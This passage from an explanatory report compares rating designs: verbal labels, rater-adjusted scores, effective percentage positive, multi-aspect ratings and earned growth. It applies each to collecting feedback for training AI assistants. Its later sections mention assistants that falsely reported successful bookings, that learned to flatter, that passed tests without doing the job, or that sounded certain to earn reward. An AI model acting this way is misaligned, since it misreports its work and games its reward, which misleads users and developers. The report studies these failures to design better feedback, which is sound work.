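On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible, compared with at most 35.8% on any verbal scale. But clients who compared freelancers still rated more than 80% of them "Above Average" or better. The labels apparently did little to make clients more critical, and mainly let those who would have given a 5 choose among three degrees of praise.

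Telling clients in a note that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference. That is surprising if clients inflate ratings to avoid harming freelancers, but they may already have assumed that an extra private question didn't count toward the score.

Verbal ratings also predicted rehiring better. Clients rehired freelancers with the top numeric mark at 1.18 times the average rate, and those they called the best they had hired at 1.56 times. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because if about 80.6% of freelancers get the top mark, they can't be rehired at more than 1 / 0.806 = 1.24 times the average rate. The numeric scale was close to that limit because clients almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a 5. Numeric ratings therefore separated acceptable from unacceptable work fairly well, and the verbal labels added distinctions among acceptable freelancers.

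Garg and Johari judge a scale by how quickly it ranks freelancers correctly. After n ratings each, the chance of ranking two freelancers in the wrong order falls roughly as e^(−rn), so a better scale has a larger r. If the platform counts only top marks, and the two freelancers earn them with probabilities p and q, then

r = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

Suppose an excellent freelancer gets the top numeric mark 85% of the time and a good freelancer gets it 80% of the time. On a verbal scale, they get the top label 45% and 30% of the time. Then r is 0.0044 for the numeric scale and 0.0243 for the verbal one. Reducing e^(−rn) to 5% takes about 690 numeric ratings per freelancer, or about 120 verbal ones. When Garg and Johari applied their own method to the trial data, the choice of words mattered more than how many points the platform assigned to each answer.

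It is less clear whether the gain would last. Average verbal ratings showed no upward trend over the 90 days, whereas the numeric scale that the same market launched in 2007 rose by about 0.3 stars in its first three months. But among clients who left at least ten ratings during the trial, ratings rose slowly with experience, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. Some of this rise may have come from clients keeping the freelancers they liked. The average client closed about three jobs during the trial and at that pace would take more than eight years to reach 100. The larger uncertainty is what would happen if the labels affected freelancers' income, because freelancers would then have a reason to ask for "best I've hired", just as car salespeople ask for a 10.

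A developer could replace an assistant's thumbs-up with a similar set of labels, such as "fine", "very good" and "one of the best answers I've had". That would spread out satisfied users' ratings, but most users would probably still give no rating. A user who enjoys flattery could also sincerely choose the top label. If the developer adds together raw scores from different signals, a signal with more spread has more influence on training, so the labels would give more weight to undeserved praise as well as deserved praise.

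### Adjusting for generous raters

A platform can also keep the scale and adjust ratings for differences between users. In the Yelp data, Stoikov and colleagues found that a rating depended more on who gave it than on the restaurant. An increase of one standard deviation in a user's average rating raised the predicted rating by 0.66 stars, while the same increase in the restaurant's average raised it by 0.42 stars.

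They then compared strict and generous users who had each rated at least five restaurants. The strictest quarter averaged below 3.38 and used the whole scale fairly evenly, while the most generous quarter averaged above 4.33 and mostly gave five stars. For each of 3,146 restaurants with more than 200 ratings, the researchers drew 20 ratings from each group and used them to predict the restaurant's overall Yelp score. For restaurants scoring 4.5, predictions from strict users' ratings were correct in 59% of cases and those from generous users' ratings in 49%, while guessing would have been right less than a quarter of the time. The gap was smaller for restaurants scoring 3.5, at 56% and 52%.

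Stoikov and colleagues propose that Yelp publish a "critics" score, based only on ratings from its strict users, alongside the ordinary average. The film site Rotten Tomatoes similarly publishes separate scores for critics and audiences.

One weakness of the test is that it measures quality by Yelp's own average, which includes ratings from both groups. Even among restaurants with hundreds of ratings, the generosity of a restaurant's raters was closely related to its score. A restaurant could score highly because it is good or because it attracts generous raters, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

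Another approach is to use everyone's ratings but subtract each rater's average. Suppose one restaurant gets 5, 5 and 4 from users who average 4.7, and another gets 4, 3 and 4 from users who average 2.7. The first has the higher raw average, 4.67 against 3.67. After subtraction, the first scores −0.03 and the second 0.97, so the order reverses. This would overcorrect if generous users choose better restaurants, but that seems to be a small problem on Yelp. The two groups' average ratings differed by 2.0 stars, while the restaurants they rated differed by only 0.3. Neither method can get any information from a user who gives every restaurant five stars.

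Developers could make this correction for paid annotators, who each judge many responses. It would be much harder for ordinary users, most of whom rate too few responses to reveal their usual standard. Subtracting a user's average also wouldn't prevent the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed. If a susceptible user approves of harmful encouragement more often than honest advice, the encouragement still scores higher on average after the subtraction.

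### Counting the buyers who say nothing

eBay's percentage positive score leaves out buyers who give no feedback. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a measure called effective percentage positive, which divides positive feedback by all transactions. Chicago Booth Review's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* (2015) describes two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. Both score 99% on the usual measure, but the first made 120 sales and the second 150, so their effective scores are about 83% and 66%.

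The measure assumes that unhappy buyers are more likely to stay silent, not that every silent buyer is unhappy. In Dellarocas and Wood's basic model, 55% of the eBay buyers who left no feedback were dissatisfied, compared with about 18% of all buyers.

Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing eBay's search rankings so that some buyers saw more sellers with high effective scores. These buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than those in a control group. Their return is better evidence than a rise in ratings would have been, because disappointed buyers tended to leave eBay without complaining. But the experiment used the measure to rank sellers. If eBay displayed it on profiles, sellers would have more reason to pester satisfied buyers for feedback, and the score would partly reflect how persistently they asked.

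The method depends on silence being fairly unusual among satisfied customers, which isn't true of people who use AI assistants. In the earlier example of an assistant with 10,000 responses, 15% of all responses were unsatisfactory. Among responses without a rating, 14.8% were, so silence is practically no evidence of whether a response was satisfactory. Meta counted silence when it measured hearts per response, and its chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

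### One question or several

Asking customers to rate several aspects of a service, as some platforms do, can inflate the overall score instead of making it more considered. In ten preregistered experiments on restaurants, holiday lets and other services, people who also rated specific aspects gave higher overall ratings to mediocre or partly bad experiences, typically by about 0.3 stars out of five. There was no significant effect when the experience had been good.

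The likely reason is that people want to be honest without being harsh. If bad service spoils a meal, a diner who can give only an overall rating has to lower it to complain, but one who can also rate the service can give that two stars and be kinder overall. Letting people rate only the bad aspects raised overall ratings, while letting them rate only the good aspects had little consistent effect. Inviting written comments did not raise overall ratings either.

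The extra kindness made the overall score less useful. In one experiment, people who read the same descriptions of a disappointing restaurant were equally unlikely to want to go there whether or not they had rated its individual aspects. But their overall rating correlated less strongly with their intentions when they had also rated the individual aspects (0.56) than when they had answered only a single question (0.67).

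An assistant's feedback form could ask separately about accuracy, tone and completeness. This would help a developer distinguish a pleasant answer from a correct one, at least when users can judge correctness. But if people respond to assistants as they do to restaurants, adding these questions would raise overall satisfaction with poor answers even if the model stayed the same. A developer who wants both kinds of information could ask some users the single overall question and others the separate ones.

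### Scores that come from the accounts

A company can avoid many of these problems by looking at what customers do. Earned growth, which Reichheld and his co-authors proposed in Harvard Business Review, measures how much of a company's growth comes from returning customers and the people they refer. It has two parts, both as a percentage of last year's revenue. Net revenue retention is what last year's customers spend this year, and earned new revenue is what new customers spend if they came through a recommendation. Then

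earned growth = net revenue retention + earned new revenue − 100%.

Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million last year. This year the same customers spend $88 million. New customers spend $30 million, of which $17 million comes from people who followed a recommendation and $13 million from people who responded to advertising or discounts. Total revenue grows 18%, but earned growth is 88% + 17% − 100% = 5%.

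Employees can't raise this figure by begging customers for a 10. It can still mislead, because a price rise or a contract that is hard to cancel can make unhappy customers spend more. The company also has to find out why new customers came, which may require another survey.

Companies that keep using satisfaction scores can check them against later behaviour, as Bain advises, and this can reveal gaming. Suppose a company has 1,000 promoters, of whom 70% buy again, and 1,000 detractors, of whom 40% do. Staff then persuade 300 typical detractors to give a 10. The NPS rises from 0 to 30, but the repeat purchase rate among promoters falls from 70% to 63%, because only 120 of the 300 new promoters buy again. When the score rises while promoters become less loyal, it may no longer measure satisfaction as it did before.

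### What an assistant could use instead of a later purchase

For some requests, a developer can check the result directly, for example by running tests on code or looking up a booking in the airline's system. Such checks would have caught the assistant that falsely reported successful bookings. But tests can be incomplete, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the job properly.

Most advice has no such test, and return visits are a poor substitute for repeat purchases as a measure of quality. A buyer on eBay usually finds out whether the goods were satisfactory before buying there again. A user may come back to an assistant because it was useful or because it was flattering, which may be why the sycophantic version of GPT-4o drew more return visits.

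Asking users again a week later could help, since some would by then have discovered that the advice was wrong. In the earlier example, users initially approved of the correct answer 90% of the time and the agreeable wrong one 95% of the time. If a share d of those who liked the wrong answer discover the mistake and change their minds, its approval falls to 0.95(1 − d). This is below 90% once d exceeds 5.3%, or about one in nineteen of those users. If half change their minds, the correct answer leads by more than 40 percentage points.

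Surveying users again after a week assumes that those who discover mistakes still answer. If they have stopped using the assistant, the second survey will overstate satisfaction. Users also won't discover every mistake within a week. Someone who received a wrong explanation of a historical event may believe it for years.

### Filtering out polite thanks

Developers who rely on users' reactions need to distinguish approval of the result from politeness. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this problem with small language models that kept learning while they worked. In most of the experiments, a model handled 30 simulated shopping requests each day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. When attempts were judged by their true outcome, the model's score on a separate set of shopping tasks rose from about 13 out of 100 to about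 62 within a week and stayed there.

Kongsilp then replaced the true outcome with a second model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version accepted messages in which a customer thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. Three of five training runs with this version collapsed on the first day, after the assistant had learned from one to three such messages. The assistants in those runs mostly stopped completing purchases.

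An improved version first decided whether a reaction clearly judged the result, and ignored it if it didn't. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned purchases for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. It also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements of satisfaction instead of 70%. Four of five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth run collapsed after learning from a single abandoned purchase.

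The four successful runs then declined, scoring 9 to 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons came from failed attempts, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. Limiting the runs judged by the true outcome to two lessons a day would help test this.

Filtering could not help when users didn't know whether the assistant had succeeded. In a second set of experiments, models handled requests such as changing a flight booking for simulated customers who could not see the company's database. These customers often sincerely thanked the model after it had failed. The filter classified these thanks correctly, yet only 20% of the conversations it accepted were successful. The larger of two small models completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Its completion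 rate fell to 13% even when it learned only from verified successes, so training on failed conversations was not the only problem.

The method therefore addresses politeness but not credence qualities, which users cannot judge even after using a product. The shopping results also depend on a simulated user that Kongsilp designed. Real users may be less polite, since Google's developers complained to their coding assistant far more often than they praised it. The instructions for the improved filter included an example almost identical to one of the messages that had misled the previous version.

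### Training on the words themselves

A numerical score doesn't show what was good or bad about a response. A correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typing errors might both score 0.8. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on written comments instead of converting them into a reward signal.

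The model learns to produce a response when given both the request and the comment that the response received. Afterwards, a user can ask for the kind of response that would earn a favourable comment. If x is the request, o a response and c the comment, the model should learn

P(o | x, c) ∝ P(o | x) × P(c | x, o).

The first factor is how likely the original model was to write the response, and the second is how likely the response was to receive that comment. Suppose the original model writes a clear answer 20% of the time and a muddled one 80%. Reviewers describe the clear answer as "correct and clear" 60% of the time and the muddled one 5%. Multiplying the factors gives 0.12 for the clear answer and 0.04 for the muddled one, so a model asked for an answer that would earn this comment should write the clear one 75% of the time.

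Luo and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics, using comments written by another AI model. Training on a fixed collection of comments raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, slightly less than the 30.4% from training only on correct answers. When the model then repeatedly generated new answers and learned from comments on them, accuracy rose to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from conventional reinforcement learning with numerical scores.

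The researchers still made some use of answer checks and numerical scores. To build the original collection, they chose problems that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and took one answer of each kind. They used numerical scores to decide which comments were favourable.

With otherwise identical settings, comments written in the style of a professional reviewer produced 35.3% accuracy, compared with 32.8% for comments in the style of an ordinary user. Some favourable comments also caused trouble. When the model prompted itself for answers that would be praised as concise, its shorter answers received that praise, and training on them made its later answers shorter still. This made training unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

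This approach preserves information that a thumbs-up or a star rating discards, and it lets developers use complaints as well as praise. It doesn't remove sycophancy, because the method treats users' comments as accurate. If users write "great answer" more often about wrong answers they like than about correct answers they dislike, a model asked for answers that earn that comment will favour the wrong ones. No real users took part in the experiments, so they could not show how serious this problem would be.

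### Estimating satisfaction from behaviour

Developers could also try to estimate the satisfaction of the majority of users, who leave no rating. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. They collected 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people on a commercial search engine. A pop-up had asked these people to rate the summary from one to five, and the search engine had recorded how long they looked at it, which links they opened and what they searched for next.

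The same behaviour can have opposite meanings. Someone who spends several minutes on a linked page may be looking for information the summary left out, or may have become curious about a related topic after reading the summary. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a language model to interpret each action in light of the search, the summary and the linked page before predicting the rating.

Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings. Older methods based on behaviour reached at most 0.41, and a language model that saw only the search and the summary reached 0.37. The improvement is modest, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. On average, the predictions were off by 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

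The method can assign a score to every search, including those by people who would ignore the pop-up, but its model was trained on ratings from people who answered. If dissatisfied users who leave quickly rarely rate a summary, the model will have few examples of how they behave. A developer could test for this by persuading a random sample of users who ignored the pop-up to give a rating, then comparing their ratings with the model's predictions.

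Better predictions of satisfaction also wouldn't make the summaries more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared users' ratings with several automatic measures of whether a summary was faithful to its sources, and the correlations were all below 0.1. The automatic measures may be unreliable, but the result is what one would expect if readers rarely check the sources.

Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction directly as a reward. The Meta team behind the AI characters was more cautious and used such predictions only to choose among finished responses. Rewarding a model for the predicted satisfaction of people who read its search summaries risks teaching it to elicit whatever reader behaviour the predictor associates with satisfaction. For example, if searching again counts against a summary, the model could get a higher reward by sounding complete and certain, so that readers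 see no reason to look further.
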